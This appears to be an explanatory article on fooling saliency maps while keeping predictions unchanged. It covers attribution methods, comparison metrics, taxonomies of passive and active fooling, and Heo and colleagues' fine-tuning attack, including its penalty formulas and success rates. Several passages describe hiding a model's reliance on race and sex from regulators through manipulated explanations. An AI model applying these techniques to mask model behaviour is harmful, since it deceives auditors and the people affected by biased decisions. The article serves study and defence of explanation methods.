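# Passive and active fooling of saliency maps by manipulating models and data

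## How saliency maps are computed and compared

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map, is a picture or list of scores showing how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores are shown as a coloured overlay. For a loan application, the parts are the fields on the form, such as income or age. A neural network may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it made a particular prediction, so people who check or repair networks often use saliency maps. A radiologist might use one to see whether a network that reports a tumour reacted to the tumour or to a stamp in the corner of the scan. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps for deep image networks, and dozens of methods have followed.

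Fooling a saliency map means deliberately changing what it shows while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same. Someone can do this by altering the model or the data, in both cases exploiting how the map is calculated. The resulting map may be merely useless (passive fooling) or support a particular false explanation (active fooling). Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that such manipulation can mislead audits, debugging and scientific work.

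### From a model to a map

In Baniecki and Biecek's notation, $f$ is the model, here a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes. Its weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and its input $x$ has parts $x_1, \dots, x_d$. An explanation method $g$ takes the model and the input and returns a score $g(f,x)_i$ for each part. When there are several classes, $f(x)$ is the score for one class, usually the predicted one, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

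The oldest gradient-based method is the plain gradient:

$$g(f,x)_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures how fast the class score rises or falls when part $i$ moves a tiny amount and everything else stays put. Gradient times input multiplies that sensitivity by the value of the part itself, so that a part with the value zero gets no credit:

$$g(f,x)_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

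For the model $f = 3a + b$ at $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the gradient is $(3, 1)$, so a small change in $a$ moves the output three times as much as the same change in $b$. Gradient times input is $(3, 2)$. The gap is smaller here because $b$ is twice as large as $a$. Both maps are correct, but the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while gradient times input splits the output of 5 into the amounts that $a$ and $b$ contribute.

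Gradients go wrong where a function flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal (for photographs, often a black image) and averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

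$$g(f,x)_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half. The average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output changed. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

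Integrated gradients requires someone to choose a baseline, and the attributions depend on that choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, works through $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each input one half. For the same model and input, the baseline $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$, since only $x_2$ differs from the baseline.

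Gradient maps of ordinary image networks also tend to look like static. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the input with random noise $\epsilon_n$ added, so that flickers which differ from copy to copy cancel out:

$$g(f,x)_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sarpong and Commey show that, as the number of copies grows, the SmoothGrad map converges to the gradient of a blurred version of $f$. This is also why SmoothGrad became a candidate defence against manipulation. The result does not hold for the variant that averages the absolute values of the gradients.

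Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale, inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. Each detector $k$ in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations $A^k$, large where its pattern turned up. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds the grids and keeps only the positive part:

$$g(f,x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

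Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. For example, if the two-position grids $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have weights $1$ and $-1$, their weighted sum is $(2, -1)$. Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class and gives the map $(2, 0)$. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph, which is why Grad-CAM maps show soft blobs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it up backwards, one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to the layer above:

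$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

$R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting unit $i$ to it. For $f = 3a + b$, the rule divides the output of 5 into 3 and 2 in a single step, the same result as gradient times input. More generally, in networks that use only ReLU units and have no constant terms, the common variant of the rule with a small stabilising number in the denominator reduces to gradient times input.

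LIME and SHAP compute scores without gradients. They run the model on many altered copies of the input $x$, with some parts blanked out or replaced, and calculate the scores from the outputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to $x$. SHAP estimates each part's average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added, often filling in missing parts from a set of reference samples.

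Most of these methods also have their own settings. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen) ran LIME repeatedly on one photograph of a match stick, changing only the random seed, and got a different map each time.

### Measuring how far two maps differ

Nobody has a correct saliency map to check the others against. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So to see how a change affects a map, experimenters usually keep the method and its settings the same and compare the map $m$ before the change with the map $m'$ after it. Four measures are commonly used for this comparison.

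Top-k overlap takes the $k$ highest-scored parts of each map and reports the share they have in common. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used the top 1,000 pixels in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, reasoning that people often care only about the most important features. Intersection over union instead divides the number of shared parts by the number of parts in either set. This gives lower scores for the same maps. An overlap of $o$ becomes $o / (2 - o)$, so 0.6 becomes about 0.43.

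Spearman rank correlation uses every part of the map. It ranks the parts of each map by score and compares the ranks. When no two parts tie, the formula, as *CLPIPS* (2026), a paper on image similarity, states it, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of parts and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of part $i$. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1 and unrelated ones come out near 0.

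Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality and tries to follow what the eye notices:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(m, m') = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + C_1)(2\sigma_{mm'} + C_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average scores of the two maps, the $\sigma^2$ terms are their variances, and $\sigma_{mm'}$ is their covariance; $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means the maps are identical. If the two maps have the same average and variance, the formula reduces to the ordinary correlation between their scores. Bansal and colleagues compared the gradient maps of two different networks on one photograph and found an SSIM of 0.52. Applying SmoothGrad with 800 noisy copies to one of the networks raised the SSIM to 0.74, although neither network had changed.

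The distance between centres of mass treats the scores as weights lying on the image, finds the balance point of each map and measures how far it moved:

$$C(m) = \sum_{i,j} m_{ij} \, (i, j)$$

with scores that are non-negative and sum to 1. This measure captures a shift of the whole highlighted region and misses any rearrangement that leaves the balance point alone.

These measures can rank two changes to a map in opposite orders. Suppose an input has six parts in a row, and the original map scores them 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Map B keeps the two highest-ranked parts in place and reverses the order of the rest. Map C moves the third and fourth parts to the top of the ranking.

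| Map | Scores | Top-2 overlap with original | Spearman | Shift of centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| C | 4, 3, 6, 5, 2, 1 | 0% | 0.54 | 0.38 |

B matches the original perfectly by top-2 overlap and C does not match it at all, but C is closer by rank correlation and by centre of mass. Somebody who looks only at the brightest spots would judge B to be closer.

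The same thing happens with real networks. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compressed the image network VGG19 by rounding its weights to 4 bits, and compared the LIME maps from before and after. The scores still correlated at 0.83, but the intersection over union of the top 20% of pixels was 0.44, meaning that roughly four in ten of the most important pixels had dropped out of the top group.

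When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel of 512 photographs by 8 brightness steps, the average overlap of the maps' top 1,000 pixels fell below 30%, but the maps' overall shape hardly changed. Their subjective impression was that, of their three measures, movement of the centre of mass tracked the visible change best. Rank correlation is also sensitive to noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that replacing a map with pure noise lowers the expected Spearman correlation at least as much as any other change, except changes that tend to reverse the original's ranks. A score near zero may therefore mean that the highlight moved, or only that the map became noise.

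Saliency scores can be negative, meaning that a part of the input counts against the class, but many displays show only absolute values. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of an image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. In the integrated-gradients and gradient-times-input maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible long after much of the network had become random. Spearman correlation with the original maps stayed high on absolute values, but on signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, so the picture of the bird gets into the map whatever the weights are. A similarity figure is hard to interpret unless its source states whether it was computed on signed or absolute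 values.

### Why the same predictions can come with different maps

A model's saliency maps can change even if it still gives the right answers. Accuracy depends only on which class $f$ ranks highest at each test input, while a map depends on how $f$ behaves around $x$. The gradient uses the slope of $f$ at $x$, and SmoothGrad uses the slopes at noisy copies of $x$. Integrated gradients uses the slopes along a line from $x$ to a baseline, which may not resemble any real input. LIME and SHAP use the model's outputs on altered copies of $x$ that are not in the test set.

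The two-input models $3a + b$ and $a + 2b$ both output 5 at $a = 1$, $b = 2$. Their gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, so $a$ ranks first in one saliency map and $b$ in the other. The models also agree at $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, so a test set made up of these three points would not distinguish them.

Some methods can produce different saliency maps for two networks that give equal outputs for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that such networks must have equal gradients, and therefore equal integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't guarantee equal maps, because it depends on a network's internal wiring, and differently wired networks can compute the same function. Grad-CAM likewise depends on what happens in one particular layer. How much someone could change the maps deliberately is a separate question, but Sarpong and Commey consider it well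 documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction.

Saliency maps can change even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Rabbi and colleagues compressed five networks trained on two simple tasks (pizza or steak, bike or bicycle), and accuracy fell only marginally. After compression to 8 bits, the LIME maps correlated with the originals at 0.99 for DenseNet161 but only 0.23 for EfficientNet-B0. For EfficientNet-B0, the top 20% of pixels overlapped by about a quarter, when two random maps would overlap by a fifth. LIME's own randomness might account for part of that, but Grad-CAM, which draws no random samples, also changed more for EfficientNet-B0 than for any of the other four networks, with a correlation of 0.67. Rabbi and colleagues also deleted and restored the highlighted regions to see how the network's confidence responded, and the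 new maps did about as well on that test as the old ones. So the new maps still described the compressed network, which computed a slightly different function that gave nearly the same answers.

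## What passive and active mean, and what an attacker can change

The compressed networks' maps changed by accident. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed maps on purpose and sorted the results into passive and active fooling. Both terms describe the map the viewer sees, which is easy to confuse with what the attacker altered to produce it.

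### Uninformative maps and false maps

Heo and colleagues further trained existing photograph classifiers for a short time, using an objective that covered both the saliency maps and the classifications. They define passive fooling as making an explanation method produce uninformative maps, and they tried three versions. The first makes the map highlight a fixed region, such as the border of the image, whatever the photograph shows. The second lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. The third moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position.

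Active fooling makes the saliency method produce false maps. These can take many forms, so Heo and colleagues concentrated on swapping the maps of two classes. In an image containing an elephant and a firetruck, the map for "elephant" highlights the firetruck, and vice versa. Such a map could mislead a viewer, whereas one that highlights the image's border is only uninformative.

In both passive and active fooling, the attacker changes the model's weights and leaves the explained photographs alone, so the terms do not indicate whether the data were manipulated. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) also applies both terms only to manipulation through training and treats altered inputs as a separate category. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) uses "passive fooling" in the same way, for models trained to produce saliency maps that highlight the edges of an image. *A Survey on Interpretability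 in Visual Recognition* (2025) gives the words an unrelated meaning, using "passive" for explaining a finished model and "active" for building the explanation into the model.

One of Heo and colleagues' examples does not fit their labels well. They trained a network to predict people's incomes, and its map gave high scores to race and sex. They then retrained it with the fixed-region technique, which they class as passive, setting the target scores of those two fields to zero, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. A regulator who looked at the new map would wrongly conclude that race and sex hardly mattered, which would help the company. Creating a specific false belief like this is active fooling by the definitions, so it seems safer to classify the finished map than the technique behind it.

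### What the attacker changes

Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks by what changes. In their notation an arrow marks the attacker's change, $\approx$ means "similar" and $\neq$ means "visibly different". Manipulating a model looks like this:

$$f_\theta \to f_{\theta'} \;\Longrightarrow\; g(f_\theta, x) \neq g(f_{\theta'}, x) \;\text{ and }\; f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta'}(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

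The inputs $x$ are the same on both sides, and only the weights differ. An attacker can change the weights by retraining the model. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, changed a network's architecture as well as its weights to attack Grad-CAM. An attacker can also replace the model with one that behaves differently on the artificial samples that LIME and SHAP generate.

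When the attacker changes the explained input, the model stays fixed:

$$x \to x' \;\Longrightarrow\; g(f, x) \neq g(f, x') \;\text{ and }\; f(x) \approx f(x')$$

The change from $x$ to $x'$ is usually too small to see.

Poisoned training data take a longer route. The attacker changes the data set from $X$ to $X'$, training turns the new data into new weights, and the new weights produce new maps:

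$$X \to X' \;\Rightarrow\; f_\theta \to f_{\theta'} \;\Longrightarrow\; g(f_\theta, X) \neq g(f_{\theta'}, X)$$

Suppose the training set consists of the three earlier points at which $3a + b$ and $a + 2b$ agree. If an attacker adds a fourth example, $(1, 0)$ with output 1, then $a + 2b$ is the only linear model that fits all four, and $b$ ranks first in the gradient map. If the output is 3, the only fit is $3a + b$, and $a$ ranks first. Either map is accurate for the model it explains, but the attacker has chosen which model that is. Baniecki and Biecek's formula for this attack has no condition on the predictions, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to add one.

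Reference data need no such condition, because neither the model nor the explained input changes:

$$X \to X' \;\Longrightarrow\; g(f, X) \neq g(f, X')$$

For a linear model, SHAP scores each input by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average over the reference samples. For example, the model $3a + b$ outputs 5 at $(1, 2)$, and with the single reference sample $(0, 0)$ the scores are $(3, 2)$. Changing the reference sample to $(1, 0)$ leaves the output at 5 but changes the scores to $(0, 2)$, which removes $a$ from the map.

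Some attackers change more than one thing. In a backdoor attack, they build a hidden reaction to a trigger into the model and later add that trigger to an input. In Baniecki and Biecek's illustration, taken from Viering and colleagues, the network labels a photograph "otter" with or without a sticker on it, but adding the sticker drastically changes the Grad-CAM map.

In *SoK*, a survey written from a security perspective, Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two standards for how closely a manipulated model's predictions must match the original's. The looser standard requires about the same accuracy, and the stricter one requires agreement on every input, including those the original gets wrong. Two models that each classify 90 of 100 photographs correctly may still disagree on 20 of them. Baniecki and Biecek's formula uses the stricter standard, while Heo and colleagues report accuracy.

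### Two surveys, two ways of sorting

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system. An attacker who controls the system controls everything between the input and what the user sees. For example, a company could take its predictions from a biased model and compute the saliency maps from a second, unbiased model, which would leave the predictions unchanged.

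The two surveys classify training-data poisoning differently. Baniecki and Biecek treat it as a way of changing data. Noppel and Wressnegger treat it as an indirect way of manipulating the model, as do Pachl, Langer and colleagues in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a later survey that borrows and simplifies Baniecki and Biecek's notation. Both choices are reasonable, since the attacker changes the data and the viewer encounters a changed model. Someone trying to prevent the attack would inspect the data, but an auditor of a finished product may have only the model.

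Reference data fit badly into the security scheme. In Noppel and Wressnegger's notation, an explanation method takes only a model and an input, so a doctored reference set could only count as tampering with the system. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) divides manipulation even more coarsely, into input-level and model-level. Since an attacker can hide a feature by manipulating only the reference samples, the finer list seems worth keeping.

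Pachl and colleagues observe that most published attacks assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, so developers and insiders are more likely than ordinary users to be able to carry them out. This is true even of many input perturbations, because attackers usually compute them from the model's gradients.

Noppel and Wressnegger also classify attacks by aim. An untargeted attack makes the map as different as possible from the original. A targeted attack steers every map towards one fixed picture. In a semi-targeted attack, the desired picture depends on the input, as when the attacker inverts each map so that important regions look unimportant.

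Heo and colleagues compare passive and active fooling to untargeted and targeted attacks, but the categories match poorly. Lowering the saliency of the top-ranked pixels is passive and untargeted, as expected. Highlighting the border is also passive, since the resulting map contains no information, but it is targeted because it steers every map towards one fixed picture. Noppel and Wressnegger classify the swap between elephant and firetruck, the standard example of active fooling, as semi-targeted.

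Their survey also covers attacks that change the prediction and either keep the original map to hide the change or alter the map too. The definition of fooling used here excludes these attacks, although the best-known experiment on human viewers uses one of them.

### The two divisions together

Crossing the kind of map with what the attacker changes gives ten combinations.

| What changes | Passive: an uninformative map | Active: a specific false map |
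|---|---|---|
| Model | The map highlights the image border for every photograph (Heo and colleagues) | The maps for "elephant" and "firetruck" trade places (Heo and colleagues) |
| Explained input | An invisible change lowers the scores of the top-ranked pixels (Ghorbani and colleagues) | An invisible change makes one photograph's map resemble another's (Baniecki and Biecek) |
| Training data | – | – |
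| Reference data | – | Biased samples make a sensitive feature look unimportant (Baniecki and Biecek) |
| Several at once | – | A trigger in the image inverts the map (Noppel and Wressnegger) |

The example of passive fooling through the input is one of three attacks that *DANCE* (2020), a paper on making saliency maps more robust, takes from Ghorbani and colleagues. Another moves the map's centre of mass. The third raises the scores of a region chosen in advance, and its effect again depends on the picture. *DANCE* used the bottom-right corner of the image, which would usually be uninformative to a viewer, but an attacker could choose a second object in the scene instead.

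An attack may be possible even if its cell is empty. For training data, Noppel and Wressnegger describe surrounding a chosen input with poisoned examples to alter its map, which could be used for passive or active fooling. They consider this a lot of effort for attacking only a few inputs, and they call the relevance of poisoning for attacks on explanations an open question. The other cells are probably empty because an attacker who makes the effort to plant a trigger or bias a reference set would want the map to show something specific.

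### When the data and the model change together

An experiment by Kindermans and colleagues (2019) is hard to place in any such table. They added the same constant to every input and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. If that layer multiplies the input $x$ by weights $W$ and adds a bias $c$, and the constant shift is $m$, the new bias is $c - Wm$:

$$W(x + m) + (c - Wm) = Wx + c$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output stays exactly the same for every input.

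The model $3a + b$ outputs 5 at $(1, 2)$. Adding 2 to $b$ changes the input to $(1, 4)$, and the model adjusted to compensate is $3a + b - 2$. The output is still 5 and the gradient is still $(3, 1)$, but gradient times input changes from $(3, 2)$ to $(3, 4)$, so $b$ now ranks above $a$.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $3a + b$ | $3a + b - 2$ |
| Input | $(1, 2)$ | $(1, 4)$ |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
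| Gradient | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(3, 2)$ | $(3, 4)$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $(0, 0)$ | $(3, 2)$ | $(3, 4)$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved along with the data | $(3, 2)$ | $(3, 2)$ |

Layer-wise relevance propagation, under the simple rule that ignores the bias, divides the shifted model's output into about 2.1 for $a$ and 2.9 for $b$, so the order reverses there too. Integrated gradients avoids the reversal only if the baseline moves with the data, because a baseline of zero meant "no signal" in the old data but not in the new.

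This can happen without any attacker. Suppose an engineer switches from storing pixel brightness on a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0. A black pixel used to have the value 0, so gradient times input always gave it a score of 0. Now it has the value −1 and can get a large score, although the photograph looks the same.

Baniecki and Biecek list the experiment as an attack through data alone, but it doesn't fit their formula for changed inputs. If only the input changed, the old model would output 7 at $(1, 4)$, and if only the bias changed, the new model would output 3 at $(1, 2)$. Together, the two changes keep the output at 5, so the experiment belongs in the row for several changes at once.

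It is harder to say which column this case belongs in, because the new map is informative but not clearly false. In the shifted model, $b$ does contribute 4 to the sum, with the constant −2 left over. The two maps describe one function in different units, and a viewer who knew about the change of units would not be misled. The case becomes fooling when someone chooses the shift in order to change the map. Any shift of $b$ greater than 1 ranks $b$ first in the map. A shift of −2 turns the input into $(1, 0)$ and the map into $(3, 0)$, so $b$ vanishes from the map although the model depends on it just as much as before. That would be active fooling, and no check of the model's outputs could reveal it.

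### Whether people notice

To recognize a false map, a viewer needs something to compare it with. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) write $A_f(x)$ for the model's explanation of an input and $A_h(x)$ for the explanation a person would give. When the label is right but the map is false, the two differ, and a person who has an $A_h(x)$ may notice. Nearly everyone has one for a photograph of an elephant, but fewer people have one for a medical scan or a loan application.

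Passive fooling often has its own weakness, because a highlighted border looks strange, especially the second time someone sees it. Piland and colleagues made their border maps harder to flag statistically by matching their entropy, a measure of how widely the highlight is spread, to that of maps from certain ordinary models. They highlighted 28 of the map's 49 cells, which gave an entropy of 3.33, against a typical 3.35. An automatic check on entropy would probably not flag these maps, but a person would still see a frame around the picture.

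In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and used Grad-CAM to highlight the words that supported the classification. They showed each participant 25 reviews with labels and highlighted words, and asked them to rate their agreement with each label from 1 to 5. Each label was randomly either the network's real one or its opposite, and the highlighted words supported whichever label was shown. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who spent under five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, leaving 140 participants and 3,500 answers.

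Average agreement was 3.74 for the real labels and 3.58 for the flipped ones, a statistically significant but very small difference ($p = 0.008$). On average, people leaned towards agreeing with labels that the experimenters had reversed, even though they could read the whole review. The network was right only 87% of the time, so some of the real labels were wrong and some of the flipped ones were right. That would narrow the gap a little, but correcting for it only raises it to about 0.2 points.

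In the experiment's deceptive cases, the label was false and the map fitted it. Fooling falsifies the map and leaves the label unchanged, so the experiment doesn't prove that people fall for false saliency maps. It also had no group that saw labels without highlighted words, so the maps may have persuaded the participants, or the participants may just have been agreeable.

Baniecki and Biecek describe a closer match, a user study in which Lakkaraju and Bastani kept the model unchanged and wrote different sets of rules to explain it, all of which reproduced its decisions well. People trusted the model less when the rules mentioned race or gender, and more when the rules mentioned features that seemed relevant to the task. The study didn't use saliency maps, but the trick is the same as in Heo and colleagues' income example. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues also demonstrated deceptive explanations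 in a user study, and point to a general tendency to overtrust explanations and systems that seem transparent.

A regulator who received the retrained income model from Heo and colleagues could probably detect some of its bias without the original model or the training data, although Heo and colleagues argue that this would be impossible. Schneider and colleagues prove that nobody can completely hide a feature's influence if two inputs differ only in that feature and get different decisions. A regulator who can run the model can test for this by changing only the race on a form. If the prediction changes, a saliency map that shows race had no influence is false. The test misses bias that works through other fields, such as occupation, and a model built to recognise artificial inputs might give unbiased predictions whenever it detects one.

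## Fine-tuning a model to display a chosen map

Heo and colleagues hid the income model's use of race and sex through ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further. They applied the same method to three large image networks and measured how often it worked, how much it reduced accuracy, and whether a careful viewer could have detected the manipulation.

### Adding the map to the training objective

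Training a classifier means adjusting its weights $w$ to make a loss as small as possible. Heo and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_F(w, w_0)$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ is small when the network gives the correct labels high probabilities, and the fooling penalty $\mathcal{L}_F$ is small when the maps look the way the attacker wants. Most versions of this penalty also use the maps of the original network, whose weights are $w_0$. $\mathcal{L}_F$ is multiplied by $\lambda$, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss. Heo and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 15.

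The method works because a saliency map is a function of the model's weights. Training uses derivatives, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and these can be computed for a loss based on the map as well as for one based on predictions. Grad-CAM already contains a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate twice, which standard software can do. Baniecki and Biecek class this kind of attack as specific to neural networks, unlike attacks that work on any model.

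The model $3a + b$ correctly outputs 5, 10 and 15 at its three data points, $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, and so does any model $w_1 a + w_2 b$ with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Suppose the penalty is the size of the gradient for $a$, which ranked first in the original map. Training can then change the weights within this family, without losing accuracy, until the model is $2.5b$. The gradient map changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(0, 2.5)$, while the outputs at the three points stay the same.

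The attacker needs the model's weights and some training data, but not the images whose saliency maps people will later inspect, because the fine-tuned weights also change the maps of unseen images.

### What each penalty does to the picture

Heo and colleagues started from three pretrained classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. For relevance propagation, they stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer or block, which gives coarse maps like those of Grad-CAM. They found these coarse maps easier to manipulate than maps that go down to single pixels. Below, "relevance maps" means the coarse kind. Using four penalties with each combination of explanation method and classifier, they produced 24 manipulated networks.

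Location fooling compares the map $h_i$ for the correct class of photograph $i$ with a fixed mask $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d} \, \lVert h_i(w) - m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of photographs and $d$ the number of positions in the map. The mask is 1 in a frame along the edges of the image and 0 inside the frame. The frame's thickness is one-seventh of the image's width, so it covers nearly half the image. In one of Heo and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a streetcar, the viewer sees a highlighted border. When they propagated the relevance scores back to individual pixels, the objects got low or negative scores, which a viewer would read as evidence against the correct label.

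Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the positions $P_i$ that ranked in the top $k$ per cent of the original map:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in P_i} |h_{i,j}(w)|$$

This formula does not determine where the highlight goes instead. In the streetcar's map, the areas that were brightest fade and others become the brightest.

Centre-of-mass fooling uses the balance point $C$ of each map:

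$$\mathcal{L}_F = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert C(h_i(w)) - C(h_i(w_0)) \rVert_1$$

Because the penalty has a minus sign, it decreases as the map's center of mass moves further from its original position. The viewer then sees the highlight on a meaningless part of the street scene.

Active fooling needs pictures that contain two kinds of object. Heo and colleagues built 1,300 of them by arranging two photographs of African elephants and two of firetrucks in a two-by-two grid. They varied the positions so that the network could not simply learn which quarter of the picture to highlight. They fine-tuned on 1,100 of these composites and kept 200 for testing. With $c_1$ for "elephant" and $c_2$ for "firetruck", the penalty on $n$ composites is

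$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d} \Big( \lVert h_{c_1}(w) - h_{c_2}(w_0) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert h_{c_2}(w) - h_{c_1}(w_0) \rVert_2^2 \Big)$$

where every map is the one for composite $i$. Each class's new map has to match the other class's old one. The classification loss still used ordinary ImageNet photographs, and Heo and colleagues call this separation the key to keeping the network accurate. In the cleanest swaps, the "elephant" map highlights the firetrucks and gives the elephants negative scores. The swap also worked on a real photograph of a circus elephant pulling a firetruck. VGG19 labelled it "Indian elephant", and the map highlighted the truck.

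### Counting a map as fooled

Each kind of fooling has its own measurement, and the fooling success rate is the share of test images on which that measurement meets a preset threshold.

| Fooling | What is measured on each image | Counts as fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Mean squared difference between map and mask | 0.2 or less |
| Top-k | Scores left on the positions that used to rank highest | 0.3 or less |
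| Centre of mass | Movement of the balance point, as a share of the image's diagonal | 0.1 or more |
| Active | Spearman correlation with the other class's old map, minus correlation with the class's own old map | 0.5 or more |

Heo and colleagues chose these thresholds by watching the maps change during training and noting the values at which the maps looked fooled. Some are lenient. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a map that is 0.6 everywhere in the frame and 0.4 inside it differs from the mask by 0.16 and passes, though a perfectly even map would fail. For a square photograph, the centre-of-mass threshold amounts to a shift of a seventh of the width. The active threshold is stricter. A new elephant map that correlates at 0.4 with the old firetruck map and at 0.1 with the old elephant map scores 0.3 and fails.

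In the reviews that the NeurIPS 2019 conference published with the paper, one reviewer argued for directly comparing the maps from before and after fine-tuning, for instance by rank correlation. That would make the four kinds of fooling easier to compare. But the correlation would also be low if a map turned into noise, whereas the success rate at least measures whether the intended picture appears.

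### How often it worked

Heo and colleagues tested passive fooling on 10,000 randomly chosen validation photographs, which they had not used for training, and active fooling on the 200 reserved composites. The table gives success rates in per cent for the explanation method that each attack targeted.

| Fooling | Targeted method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
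| Location | Relevance | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Top-k | Relevance | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Centre of mass | Relevance | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Active, "elephant" map | Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Active, "elephant" map | Relevance | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Active, "firetruck" map | Grad-CAM | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
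| Active, "firetruck" map | Relevance | 95.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 |

Passive fooling worked on most photographs in every case except location fooling of DenseNet121's relevance maps. Active fooling was much less reliable. For relevance maps, it succeeded on nearly all composites with VGG19, about a third with ResNet50, and none with DenseNet121. The attack on VGG19's Grad-CAM maps was meant to swap the firetruck and elephant maps, but it changed the firetruck map in 70% of the composites and the elephant map in only 1%.

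DenseNet121's maps changed despite its scores of zero. In Heo and colleagues' examples, the highlight often spread over both elephants and firetrucks, so an attempt at active fooling produced something closer to passive fooling. They suspect that the strict threshold and the network's complexity each explain part of the failure, but three networks are too few to tell whether they are right.

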